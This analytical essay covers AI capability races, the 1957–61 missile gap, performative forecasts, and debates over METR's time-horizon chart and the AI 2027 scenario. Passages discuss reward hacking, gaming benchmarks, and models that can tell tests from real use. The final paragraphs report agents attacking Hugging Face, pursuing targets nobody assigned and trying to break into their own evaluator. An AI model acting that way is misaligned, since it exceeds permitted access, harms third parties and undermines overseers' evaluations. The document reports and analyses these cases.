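Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace that certainty with a probability. They first circulated the work in 2022 as *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Two states compete, and state *i* wins with probability

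P(*i* wins) = exp(*m* · *kᵢ*) / ( exp(*m* · *kᵢ*) + exp(*m* · *kⱼ*) )

where *k* is a state's capability minus its safety. The number *m* is the race's decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in capability raises the chance of winning. If *m* is zero, the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65% when *m* is 6, and 88% when *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into that of Armstrong and colleagues.

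Public information is the most dangerous condition only when decisiveness (*m*) is high. In the main example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, where enmity is 0.9 and *µ* is 1.44, this happens above *m* = 6. Below 6, private information is more dangerous than public information, but near zero all three conditions are safe because cutting corners hardly improves anyone's chances. Having no information is never more dangerous than having private information.

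Publishing capabilities still has two opposing effects, as in the two-team example. Rivals may find that they are far apart and relax, or find that they are close and compete harder. When luck matters more, close rivals gain less from dropping each precaution, so they quickly become more careful. Under secrecy, much of the danger comes from weak states that take risks because they suspect they are behind, and a moderate increase in the role of luck changes their behaviour less. Albert Einstein acted on a mistaken fear about a rival, and later said that he would not have supported work on the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

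Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. They give the winner a share *γ* of the responsibility for overall safety, between one half and one, and the loser the rest. If the winner's safety level is 0.9 and the loser's is 0.3, overall safety is 0.9 when only the winner counts, but 0.6 when they share responsibility equally. When responsibility is shared, each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer, much as countries do too little about pollution that drifts across borders. In the simulations, sharing responsibility raises the risk under all three conditions. AI resembles the shared case more closely, since a company in second place can also lose control of a model.

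Learning that a rival is far ahead doesn't always make a laggard more cautious. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model, a laggard avoids using a risky technology if it is not very capable or the rivalry is moderate. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite another model in which a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology is a new version of an existing one, because developers then know what their money will buy. Much of current AI development fits that description. But in some areas downloadable models catch up with the frontier within months, so a small lead in capability has not yet brought a permanent advantage. It might if AI systems took over AI research and the lead then grew by itself. In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu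 and colleagues note that leading AI laboratories regularly published results about capabilities and still invested significantly in safety, which the earlier model would not predict. They also warn readers not to rely heavily on any single model, including their own.

### The gap between rivals and the distance to the prize

Both race models are about the gap between rivals, whereas an aggregate trend line, such as METR's doubling time for all leading AI models, shows how fast the field is moving and roughly when it might reach a given level. Neither race model includes a date. Both fix the prize, the number of competitors and their resources before the race begins, so they can't directly predict what happens when competitors learn that the prize is near.

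Such news could still change the models' inputs, for example by attracting a new competitor. If a third team joins the race in the example above, with *e* at 1 and *µ* at 2, the risk rises from 0% to 33% with no information, from 33% to 50% with private information, and from 42% to 53% with public information. News that AI will soon be powerful could also raise enmity, which in Emery-Xu and colleagues' account depends partly on how much a state would lose if its rival won.

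A trend line might also help developers judge their own position. Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2013 that AI researchers were effectively in the no-information condition, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. A reliable forecast of when models will reach a given level removes some of that ignorance, and both models suggest that such ignorance is safer than private knowledge. But if trackers stopped measuring trends, developers would still make their own forecasts and governments would be the ones left uninformed, so this risk does not justify stopping.

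Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states which expect fast and certain progress probably also believe the race is decisive. Their best example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ran from 1 pound to 44 tons, and physicists in the rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take. Its spending on the bomb rose steeply, and safety received a smaller share. This is the closest historical parallel to a trend line that intensifies a race, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have increased spending anyway.

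A company leaderboard, a national gap estimate and an anonymous trend line therefore call for different degrees of caution.

A company leaderboard shows who is ahead and by how much on the skills it measures. Leading AI models often have similar scores, and theoretical models of races suggest that close rivals are the main concern. But companies can test each other's released models themselves, so they learn little from the leaderboard. Investors and company directors learn more, and they may press a company in second place to move faster. A score for an unreleased model would be more sensitive, because rivals couldn't obtain it on their own.

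*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some experimental evidence about people who know they are behind. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between Safe moves, which advanced them one step, and Unsafe moves, which advanced them one and a half. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately, but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. Among 338 participants, those who were behind chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead. Participants also tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and the opponent's previous move predicted their choices more reliably than whether they were ahead or behind.

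The researchers had not preregistered either finding as a hypothesis, and the hypotheses they had preregistered failed. The effect of being behind was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. The researchers also didn't vary what players knew about each other, so the experiment can't show whether publishing a score makes people less careful. It does suggest that news of a rival cutting corners could do more harm than news of a rival's score.

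Estimates of the gap between countries, such as the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of how far Chinese open-weight models trail on cyber tasks, need the most caution. States can be far more hostile to each other than companies, and a government can't buy access to a rival's secret systems to check the estimate. Officials can also use such a figure to argue against regulation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. A tracker that publishes a national estimate should state exactly which models and skills it covers, because readers will otherwise mistake a lag in one skill for the overall gap between two countries.

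An anonymous trend line reveals the least about the gap between developers, but a company that knows its own model's score can still see how far it is from the line, though not who is in front. Other readers can often identify a point by its release date. METR's choice not to colour models by company therefore mainly makes its chart harder to read as a contest between firms. The chart still shows the pace of the whole field, which could draw in money and new competitors.

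### The missile gap of 1957 to 1961

The formal models assume that published information is true. In the late 1950s, Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead of them in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), when it was behind.

The Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957 and soon afterwards launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies then had to forecast the size of a missile force that they could hardly observe. In December 1957 they estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs some time between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). They lowered their forecasts over the next two years, but by far too little. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history, compare the forecast of February 1960 with the number of launchers that analysts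 later established:

| Middle of | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| 1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| 1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

When the agencies made this forecast, they had not identified a single Soviet ICBM launch site. They knew from flight tests that the missile worked, assumed that Soviet leaders would want many of them, and projected a smooth build-up. But the Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of the first model and wait for a better one. A draft CIA briefing from February 1961 says that the evidence on deployment was so poor that the analysts would have preferred to give no numbers, but that they gave some because the threat was so important.

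The estimates were secret, but politicians on both sides used their conclusions in public. Greg Thielmann explains in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that the early forecasts gave the number of missiles the Soviet Union could build, and many politicians mistakenly compared this with the number the United States planned to build. The Defense Department did not start presenting what the Soviet Union would probably do until January 1960. Senators suspected that the government had changed its measure to make the threat look smaller.

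Both Americans and Soviets gained from high estimates of Soviet missile numbers. The US Air Force benefited as an institution when the Soviet threat looked larger, and John F. Kennedy, then running for president, used the supposed gap against the party in power. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of missiles he did not have, and told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power.

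Kennedy sped up the building of American Polaris missile submarines soon after he took office in January 1961, and again in March, when the plan grew to 29 boats with 464 missiles, according to *Promise and Power*, Shapley's biography of his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. According to Christopher Preble, two additions that year raised the defence budget by more than 15% in total. He argues that the administration perpetuated the myth of a missile gap to justify its build-up.

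The forecasts were only partly to blame. The CIA's history concludes that they contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and points to the shock of Soviet successes in space and to how people compared the numbers in public. Some scepticism is fair, since the CIA was judging its own work. But there were also good military reasons to want Polaris. A submarine that the enemy can't find survives a surprise attack, which makes it valuable even to the side that is ahead.

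In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the United States nevertheless had more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1965. Programmes that a mistaken forecast helped to justify can continue after the forecast is corrected.

Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the missile gap as a race under private information, in which a country that wrongly thought it was behind took more risks. They suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. The case fits their model only partly, because the United States mostly built more missiles, whereas states in the model cut safety. Their other cases show that secrecy can also help. After Sputnik publicly revealed that the United States was close behind, the United States hurried its satellite programme. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons without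 setting off a race with its neighbours. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it independently.

An organisation tracking AI capabilities today can easily avoid some of the mistakes of 1957 to 1961. It can distinguish what a rival could do from what the rival will probably do, and compare the two sides using forecasts made with the same method. When it publishes a range, it should expect some readers to quote only the alarming end. The analysts kept their estimates secret and the numbers still influenced an election, so the case gives little support for publishing nothing.

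### *Situational Awareness* and the call for a Manhattan Project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He extended trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency to argue that AI could match human researchers by about 2027. He also argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China and that its government would eventually take charge of the effort, which he compared to the Manhattan Project. The essays therefore made claims about both the trend in AI capabilities and the gap between the two countries, as the scenario *AI 2027* later did.

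Five months later, on 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its annual report. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence. The report described the two countries as "neck and neck" in critical technologies (The Decoder, *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*). Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that countries which are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power, according to an Effective Altruism Forum post that reproduces his remarks.

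Nobody appears to have documented that the essays led to the recommendation, although both favoured a United States victory and used the Manhattan Project as a model. In a forum discussion titled *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, a commenter guessed that Ivanka Trump's sharing of the essays on social media might have been the more significant moment. The commenter was speculating about Donald Trump's thinking, which is not evidence of what the commissioners read. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is also obvious enough that the essayist and the commissioners could have reached it separately.

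The commissioners' stated reasons were that the countries were close and that the winner would gain a great deal. In the models, public information is most likely to increase danger under those conditions. A tracker's accurate estimate of the gap could have contributed to the belief that the countries were close, and an anonymous trend line could have contributed to the belief that the prize was near.

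## Judging whether a forecast could become a target

People who believe that powerful AI is near may speed up its arrival, even without pressure from rivals. An investor who expects agents to do a week's work by 2028 has a reason to invest now in the companies that would sell them. A developer might plan its training runs around the expected date, and its suppliers might plan their factories around it too.

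If buyers and journalists compare models by a single number, developers also have a reason to train for that number. Under Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. A company that trained on tasks like METR's could raise its models' time horizons without making them much better at real work. That would mislead people who rely on the measurement, but would do little to speed up AI.

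### Forecasts that change their own results

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In ordinary statistics, the data come from a fixed source, and the forecaster looks for the model with the smallest error. The paper lets the source depend on which model the forecaster uses.

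Their simplest example is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The same arithmetic works for an invented AI forecast. Suppose a tracker publishes a probability *f* that AI agents will manage month-long projects by a certain date, and that the true probability *p*, once readers have acted on the forecast, is

p = 0.7 + 0.2 · (f − 0.5)

If the tracker forecasts 50%, the forecast has no effect on the outcome, and the true chance is 70%. For every 10 points the tracker adds to its forecast, investors put in enough extra money to raise the true chance by 2 points.

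If the tracker works out that the chance is 70% and publishes that, the chance rises to 74%. If it then publishes 74%, the chance rises to 74.8%. The figures approach 75%, where the forecast and the true chance agree and the tracker has no reason to revise. Perdomo and colleagues call this a performatively stable point. If a tracker made many such forecasts at 75%, three-quarters of them would come true and its record would look perfect, even though 5 of those 75 percentage points came from readers' reactions to the forecasts.

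The updates settle because each round closes four-fifths of the remaining gap. More generally, according to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, repeated updating is guaranteed to reach a single stable point only if the world's response to the forecast is weak enough and the forecaster's measure of error meets some requirements. With a stronger response, the forecasts may never settle.

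The example also shows that rewarding forecasters for accuracy can encourage them to exaggerate. The forecast that gives the tracker the smallest average squared error is 83%, although the true chance would then be only about 77%. Exaggerating pushes the outcome closer to certainty, which makes it easier to predict, and this reduces the error slightly more than overstating the chance increases it. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that in other cases the stable forecast can have a far larger error than the one with the smallest error, but the paper measures only error, not whether the outcome is good for anyone.

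Prediction markets reduce the temptation. According to *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), a market in which each trader has little weight ends up close to a point where forecast and outcome agree. Here that point would be 75%, which still includes the 5 points added by readers' reaction. A tracker famous enough to move investment by itself is more like a single very large trader, so this result may not apply to it.

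Publishing a forecast can also make it less likely to come true. If a high forecast mainly led governments to slow AI down, the 0.2 in the formula would be negative, and the stable point would be about 67%. Trackers that publish as a warning hope for this effect. Nobody appears to have measured this number for any real AI forecast, so people who disagree about METR's chart or *AI 2027* are mostly guessing how large it is, and sometimes whether it is positive or negative.

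### How Moore's law became a schedule

Moore's law is the best-known technology forecast that an industry turned into a schedule. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year. In 1975 he revised this to every two years. Courtland notes in *Q&A* that many people credit Carver Mead, a Caltech professor and colleague of Moore's, with popularising the phrase "Moore's law".

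Carver Mead and Gordon Moore both saw Moore's law as a result of human behaviour rather than a law of nature. Mead said in a 1992 talk that it might look like a physical law in retrospect, but that for someone living through it, the law was about human activity, vision and "what you're allowed to believe". *Carver Mead on Human Potential* quotes a similar remark from a 2001 interview, in which he added that people limit themselves by what they believe is possible. Moore called the law "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy" in 2000. He explained that companies knew they would fall behind if they moved more slowly than the curve, so everybody invested enough to keep up. The abstract of a 2006 newsletter article by Moore repeats the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy".

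Fear of rivals was probably only part of the reason the chip industry treated the forecast as a target. Its suppliers also needed to coordinate. A new generation of chips needs lithography machines, light-sensitive chemicals, test equipment and design software, mostly from different companies. Each is of little use until the others are ready, so a machine maker that finishes two years early has nobody to sell to. From the 1990s the industry published shared roadmaps that set out what each kind of equipment would have to achieve and by when. A supplier could then spend years developing a machine for chips that nobody had yet designed, fairly confident that the other suppliers were working to the same date.

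How much this sped up the industry is uncertain. Moore and Mead were well placed to see the effect, but they were speaking from memory, and nobody can observe how chips would have developed without the prediction. Smaller transistors were also cheaper and faster, so companies would have wanted them anyway. Moore's 1975 revision also shows that belief alone does not set the pace.

How well the comparison with AI holds depends on the forecast. Engineers can turn a target for transistor density directly into specifications for a lens or a chemical. They can't do the same with a 16-hour time horizon, because it doesn't specify how much computing power, what data or which training method would produce it. A METR researcher, writing personally in an online discussion, similarly argued that Moore's law probably sped up chip development by making it possible to plan for the next generation, and that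 such planning is much harder with time horizons. Forecasts of computing power are more like the chip industry's roadmaps, because chip makers and electricity companies can build to them, and both have to start years in advance.

### The argument against METR's chart

METR published its time-horizon chart on 19 March 2025, and within a year it had an audience far outside AI research. Bloomberg's podcast Odd Lots covered it in an April 2026 episode, *Understanding the Most Viral Chart in Artificial Intelligence*. According to a written summary of the episode, investors widely use the chart to argue for AI's growth. In the introduction to Latent Space's *METR’s Joel Becker on exponential Time Horizon Evals*, the hosts complain that the chart reaches millions of people who neither understand nor care about its error bars.

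The fullest case that this fame does harm is *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in June. Its author built one of the tasks in METR's test suite and is now "less proud" of that kind of work. The argument has five steps:

- The value of a measurement depends on whose decisions it informs.
- The most widely read uses of the chart do not emphasise safety more than other writing about advanced AI does.
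- Its fame among investors has probably brought more money into AI.
- That money benefits companies and their backers, while everyone else bears the risks.
- Like Moore's law, the chart therefore helps to cause the growth that it describes.

The author concludes, with some uncertainty, that the chart increases the risk that AI ends humanity.

The essay bases its claim about who uses the chart on a handful of prominent examples. Kevin Roose wrote in the New York Times that optimists cite the chart to show that human-level AI is close, while people worried about safety cite it as evidence of approaching disaster. Rogé Karma used it in the Atlantic as evidence against an AI bubble. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that global stock markets had come to depend on it, which sounds at least partly like a joke. The author admits that the list is neither complete nor unbiased, and it would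 not include private uses, such as those in government.

The claim about money rests mainly on one essay from January 2026 by Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia. Sequoia's *2026* calls the performance of long-running agents the "one exponential curve to bet on" and cites METR's measurements, which give a doubling time of about seven months. It forecasts that agents will "work reliably" on tasks that take an expert a full day by 2028, a full year by 2034 and a century by 2037. It also says founders should plan for this because the ambitious version of their roadmap is now the realistic one.

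"Reliably" is too strong a word for a 50% horizon. METR (2026) noted in the same month that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and that doubling the horizon does not double the work AI can take over. Sequoia's figures are more cautious than its wording, though. Its essay says that agents can probably work reliably for about 30 minutes today, a tenth of the 50% horizon that METR then gave for Claude Opus 4.5. If that time doubled every seven months, it would reach an eight-hour day after four doublings, in the spring of 2028. On METR's faster trend since 2024, the same four doublings would take less than a year, so any investors planning by the essay were using the slower trend.

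Sequoia's advice is good evidence that investors tell founders to plan for the curve, but weaker evidence that the chart influenced investment. Only a small part of the essay is about METR. It gives other reasons for optimism, chiefly that Claude Code and other coding agents had become much more useful in the preceding weeks. The acknowledgements include several people from OpenAI and Anthropic who read drafts, among them Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. A firm with those contacts would have heard about the progress of agents without METR. Smaller investors have no such access, and the chart may matter more to them. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* says that venture capitalists follow one another, which is plausible, but it doesn't name any who did so in this case.

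The essay's account of who gains from the chart is its most doubtful part. The author argues that the chart adds more for investors than for the public, because ordinary people already know roughly what AI can do from using it. But using a chatbot teaches people about the current model and very little about the speed of change, which is what the chart adds. The author partly concedes this by noting that most people's impressions are about six months old, and also accepts that governments may be learning something useful.

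### Testing the chart's effect

A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* points out that the models from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out before the chart, so the chart cannot have affected them. The speed-up also began with the reasoning models of 2024, before the chart was published in March 2025, so the chart can't have caused it. This timing doesn't show whether the chart has helped to sustain the faster pace since then.

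The same commenter argues, less convincingly, that AI progress follows scaling laws, which relate a model's capability to its size, data and computing power, and that these laws do not depend on anyone's will. A scaling law may predict what a developer gains from ten times the computing power, but somebody still has to decide to buy it. If the chart persuades investors to pay for it, models improve sooner, even though the scaling law stays the same.

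The METR researcher who compared time horizons with chip roadmaps proposed a more practical test. The researcher accepted that a famous measurement creates some hype, and listed three things that would happen if the chart's main effect were faster investment in self-improving AI. Companies would ask METR how to make their models better agents, businesses would choose their AI supplier by time horizon, and company roadmaps, leaked or public, would set goals such as a 16-hour horizon by the second quarter.

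No developer is publicly known to have asked METR for advice on agents, but this is weak evidence that none is treating METR's curve as a target. Only METR and the company involved would know of a request. The leading developers would also have little reason to ask, since they employ far more people who train agents than METR does, and a developer could treat the curve as a target without contacting METR.

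The limited evidence on sales points against a large effect. Sequoia tells founders to sell agents on value and outcomes and to check whether the agents work reliably, but does not suggest quoting a time horizon to customers. In the discussion with the METR researcher, a commenter writing as an employee of a leading developer said that ordinary users don't know or care about benchmark results. The commenter added that the company wanted models that handle long tasks for its own reasons, which had nothing to do with METR's benchmark. Both the commenter and the METR researcher have an interest in believing that the benchmark has little influence.

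The evidence on roadmaps is more mixed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly said he expected time horizons of several days in 2026. Describing future models in METR's unit is a step towards setting a target, but he may have been predicting what OpenAI's existing plans would produce. The METR researcher thinks companies already believed in AI that improves AI, and openly aimed for it. If so, the chart may have given them a convenient unit for a goal they had chosen for other reasons.

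All three signs concern developers and their customers. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* is mostly about investors, and it states explicitly that its argument does not require laboratories to aim for the chart. Both sides could therefore be right if developers ignore the chart while their investors study it.

Developers may also train models to do well on the measurement itself. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, notes that the best models' horizons were between one and four hours for most of that year, and that METR's suite then had only 14 tasks of that length. The tasks, whose descriptions were public, were mostly cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems. A developer could buy or generate similar problems to train on, and one or two extra successes would noticeably raise its model's horizon.

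The post does not accuse anyone of doing this. Developers were already training hard on programming and machine learning because customers pay for them, so one cannot tell from a rising horizon whether anyone had METR in mind. A METR employee replied that the exponential trend still holds if one fits other curves to the data, but this answers a different criticism in the post and does not address the overlap between METR's tasks and the developers' commercial priorities. The post's author also suspects that the chart has influenced large investments, but admits to having no first-hand knowledge of those decisions.

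The weaknesses of METR's graph would make any influence it has more troubling. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises its contrived tasks and its small, biased sample of human testers. It also raises the concern that even experts were won over because the graph looked rigorous and fitted what they already believed. If these criticisms are right, an investor who relied on the graph would be risking other people's money on a measurement less solid than it appears.

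### *AI 2027* and its readers

METR's chart also reached readers through the scenario *AI 2027*, for which the AI Futures Project used time horizons to estimate when AI would automate programming. The scenario makes a better target than the chart in one respect, because it describes particular achievements by a leading company and dates each one. It also has a year in its title. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that by the time of publication the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for an explosion in AI capability from 2027 to 2028. The team kept 2027 in the title because he still thought it the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying.

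Saffron Huang, who studies AI's effects on society at Anthropic, objected soon after it appeared and set out her case in a conversation for the online magazine Reboot (*The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*). She argued that it stressed its authors' forecasting credentials and told a single smooth story, which makes the near future look inevitable to readers who have not thought much about AI. Such readers, she said, learn little about where anyone could have chosen differently. She asked why the forecasters would fix people's attention on one line through the graph if their uncertainty covers most of it. She compared the effect with venture capital, where hype about a product attracts money that then helps it win the market.

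*AI 2027* anticipates part of this by describing itself as neither a recommendation nor an exhortation. A footnote says that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy, that its writers "emphatically are not doing this", and that they hope the events they describe never happen. There is no reason to doubt them. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over safety concerns. But a footnote about intentions can't settle what effects the scenario will have, and the formula above does not include the tracker's hopes.

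By Huang's account, Kokotajlo gave her a better answer. He did not want the scenario to become a self-fulfilling prophecy, but he did not think it would influence the companies much. Policy proposals would follow, and he thought people would understand them better once they knew where AI was heading by default. He also preferred a broad public debate to persuading a few powerful people in private. Huang thought Kokotajlo probably underrated his influence, and that the team could have waited and published the scenario and the proposals together.

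A scenario can alarm the public yet leave developers unmoved if they already believed most of it. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from a research institute that has long warned about AI, noted that the scenario's timeline was close to the views of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and probably to Altman's. Anthropic had itself predicted very powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6%, which shows that outside forecasters are sometimes more cautious than developers. *AI 2027* opens by citing the predictions of the three leading companies' chief executives, so at least part of the forecast passed from the companies to the forecasters.

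One critic called the scenario a pitch to investors for OpenAI, since its fictional leading company, OpenBrain, has annualised revenue of $191 billion and is worth $8 trillion by October 2027. The critic did not think Kokotajlo intended this, and gave no example of an investor who had read it that way. The scenario does resemble a pitch, though. Even if it ends with everyone dead, a story in which one company pulls ahead of all the others and automates its own research would suit a company that was raising money.

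In government, the best-known reader is the American vice president, J. D. Vance, who told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it were getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause. Vance took the subject seriously, but this doesn't show that the scenario changed a policy, and his answer could support both caution and a race with China. In industry, Huang, who also read the scenario, said it gave her nothing she could use in her own work and that a friend in AI safety had found it discouraging.

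### Telling a citation from a changed decision

Citations of a forecast are easy to find, but they are weak evidence that it influenced a decision. Someone who has already decided to invest will look for a chart that supports the decision, and the public record will look the same as if the chart had come first. Better evidence would be an investment memo that uses the forecast's figure to set an amount, a developer's plan in which a date moved after a new measurement, or testimony about the alternative from someone who was present when the decision was made. Even if a forecast changed one firm's decision, it may not have changed the pace of AI, since another investor might have supplied the same money.

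Trackers could learn more by studying what people do when the published numbers change but the models do not. METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026 and corrected its curve-fitting in March, and both changes altered the horizons of models that were already on sale. Anyone who planned by the chart should have reconsidered their plans, while people who used it only as an illustration would have just replaced the picture. A correction changes only *f* in the formula, which is what estimating the 0.2 requires. The effect might be too small to detect among all the other news about AI, but METR could at least ask some of the investors and officials who use its figures what they did in response.

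Before publication, a tracker can only make an informed guess about whether a forecast will become a target. The answer depends on whether a reader could turn the figure into a work plan, whether a good score earns money or publicity, and whether the people able to speed up AI would learn anything new. ARC Prize designs its benchmarks as targets. A forecast of computing demand could plausibly become one, because a chip maker can build a factory to meet that demand. The time horizon is most likely to affect investors who lack Sequoia's contacts. *AI 2027* is most likely to affect politicians, who may respond to the same date by slowing AI down or by trying to reach the predicted capabilities first.

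## Weighing the benefits of publishing against faster AI development

A forecast that speeds up AI development may still be worth publishing if governments, safety teams and the public make good enough use of it. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023) is one of the few attempts to weigh these benefits against the effects of faster development. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became METR. The team was testing language-model agents and asked him to explain publicly why he wanted it to publish more. He gave only his own views and warned that the post was not a complete or convincing argument.

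He wanted the team to share its tasks, results and descriptions of what agents do well and badly. He was also willing to share small improvements in agent design where they were hard to separate from the results. He expected three benefits. First, companies would take better precautions, because what they spend on protecting a model from theft depends on how much harm they think a stolen copy could do. Second, governments would make better policy, because short of a disaster, they act in response to evidence of dangerous capabilities. Third, there would be fewer surprises, which matters because even a cautious company can fail if it wrongly assumes that its model cannot tell a test from real use.

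Christiano thought publishing would speed up AI development less than many people feared. The companies pushing hardest to advance AI were already short of chips and trained staff, so extra enthusiasm would not speed them up much. Because their employees worked with the models every day, a published result would also teach them less than it would teach an official or an academic.

His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing are 5 to 10 times the harm from speeding up AI development. He also thought that better understanding could realistically cut the risk from AI by "tens of percent". If the cut were 20%, his ratio would put the harm from acceleration at 2% to 4% of the risk. But he offered no calculation for either figure and said that the benefit was hard to quantify. He had also helped to start the evaluation project, which raises the suspicion of bias. He replied that he had backed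 the project because he already believed in measurement. That explains why his arguments all support the same conclusion, but it doesn't make him a neutral judge.

He argued that keeping the public ignorant could itself be catastrophic, so staying silent is not the safe default. This seems right, and it means that a tracker needs a reason to withhold a measurement as much as it needs one to publish it.

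### A day now for half a day later

The harm from speeding up AI development is low partly because faster progress now may mean slower progress later. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they were spending only millions on turning those models into agents, many easy improvements would remain, and someone could make them all at once when the models were stronger and more dangerous. Making those improvements early would leave fewer to make later.

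Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back 0.5 days later, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9. He also guessed that an extra day once AI is very powerful is worth about two days now, because more people will be working on the risks and they will have real failures to study. If *r* is the number of days returned and *v* is the value of a later day measured in present days, then

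net effect = *r* · *v* − 1

With his central guesses, this is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the acceleration has no net effect. If only 0.2 days come back, the world loses the equivalent of 0.6 present days, and if 0.9 days come back, it gains the equivalent of 0.8. The net effect is zero whenever *r* equals 1 / *v*.

| Value of a later day (*v*) | 0.2 days returned | 0.5 days returned | 0.9 days returned | Break-even return |
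|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 1 day |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0 | +0.8 | 0.5 days |
| 4 | −0.2 | +1.0 | +2.6 | 0.25 days |

The result depends on what people spend the money on. Christiano notes in a footnote that *r* must average zero over all kinds of progress, because speeding up everything by a day just moves the whole timeline forward by a day. He expects *r* to be above zero for software and well below zero for more and better chips. If *r* were −0.2, each day of acceleration would be equivalent to losing 1.4 days. By this reasoning, a publication does less damage if it persuades someone to fund an agent start-up than if it persuades a chip maker to build a factory.

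Christiano's two estimates are not strictly consistent, because if acceleration did exactly zero harm, the benefits could not be 5 to 10 times as large as the harm. He evidently did not mean the estimates to be exact, since he wrote in another footnote that further acceleration in 2023 was harmful on balance. Both are rough impressions, and a tracker should not quote either as a finding.

People who replied to the post raised two further problems. First, the calculation assumes that the later days will arrive. If there is a 20% chance that the next jump in capability causes a disaster before they do, the expected return is 0.8 × 0.5 × 2, or 0.8 present days, a net loss of 0.2. Second, spending money on agents now helps engineers learn how to get more out of stronger models later, which would lower *r*, possibly below zero.

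By 2026 both of Christiano's inputs had probably changed in ways that make acceleration more harmful. Developers and investors no longer neglect agents, and Sequoia tells founders to plan around their growth, so fewer easy improvements remain. The more valuable later days are also closer, and some may have arrived. As *v* falls towards 1, breaking even requires regaining nearly the whole lost day later. Someone who found his calculation persuasive in 2023 should therefore consider acceleration more harmful today than they did then.

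### What became of the agents

Christiano worried less about speeding up agents than about speeding up AI in general, because he expected agents to be unusually safe. The agents he had in mind took steps that people could read, and a person would have approved each one. He thought this design did little to encourage reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task. So it seemed to him that agents could reach human-level usefulness before any serious reward hacking occurred.

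Oliver Habryka objected in a reply that the fastest way to build agents would be to train them end to end in complicated environments. In such training, the developer rewards the final result and leaves the model to find its own steps, which may be hard to audit. Habryka considered this among the worst ways AI could develop. He still thought sharing capability information was good overall, so his objection adds to the harms in Christiano's comparison but does not dispute the benefits.

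Events have supported Habryka's view of how developers would train agents. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the agents went after targets nobody had given them and tried to break into the system evaluating them. Amodei also admitted to similar but less serious incidents at Anthropic, and blamed them partly on broken training environments that the company had failed to filter out.

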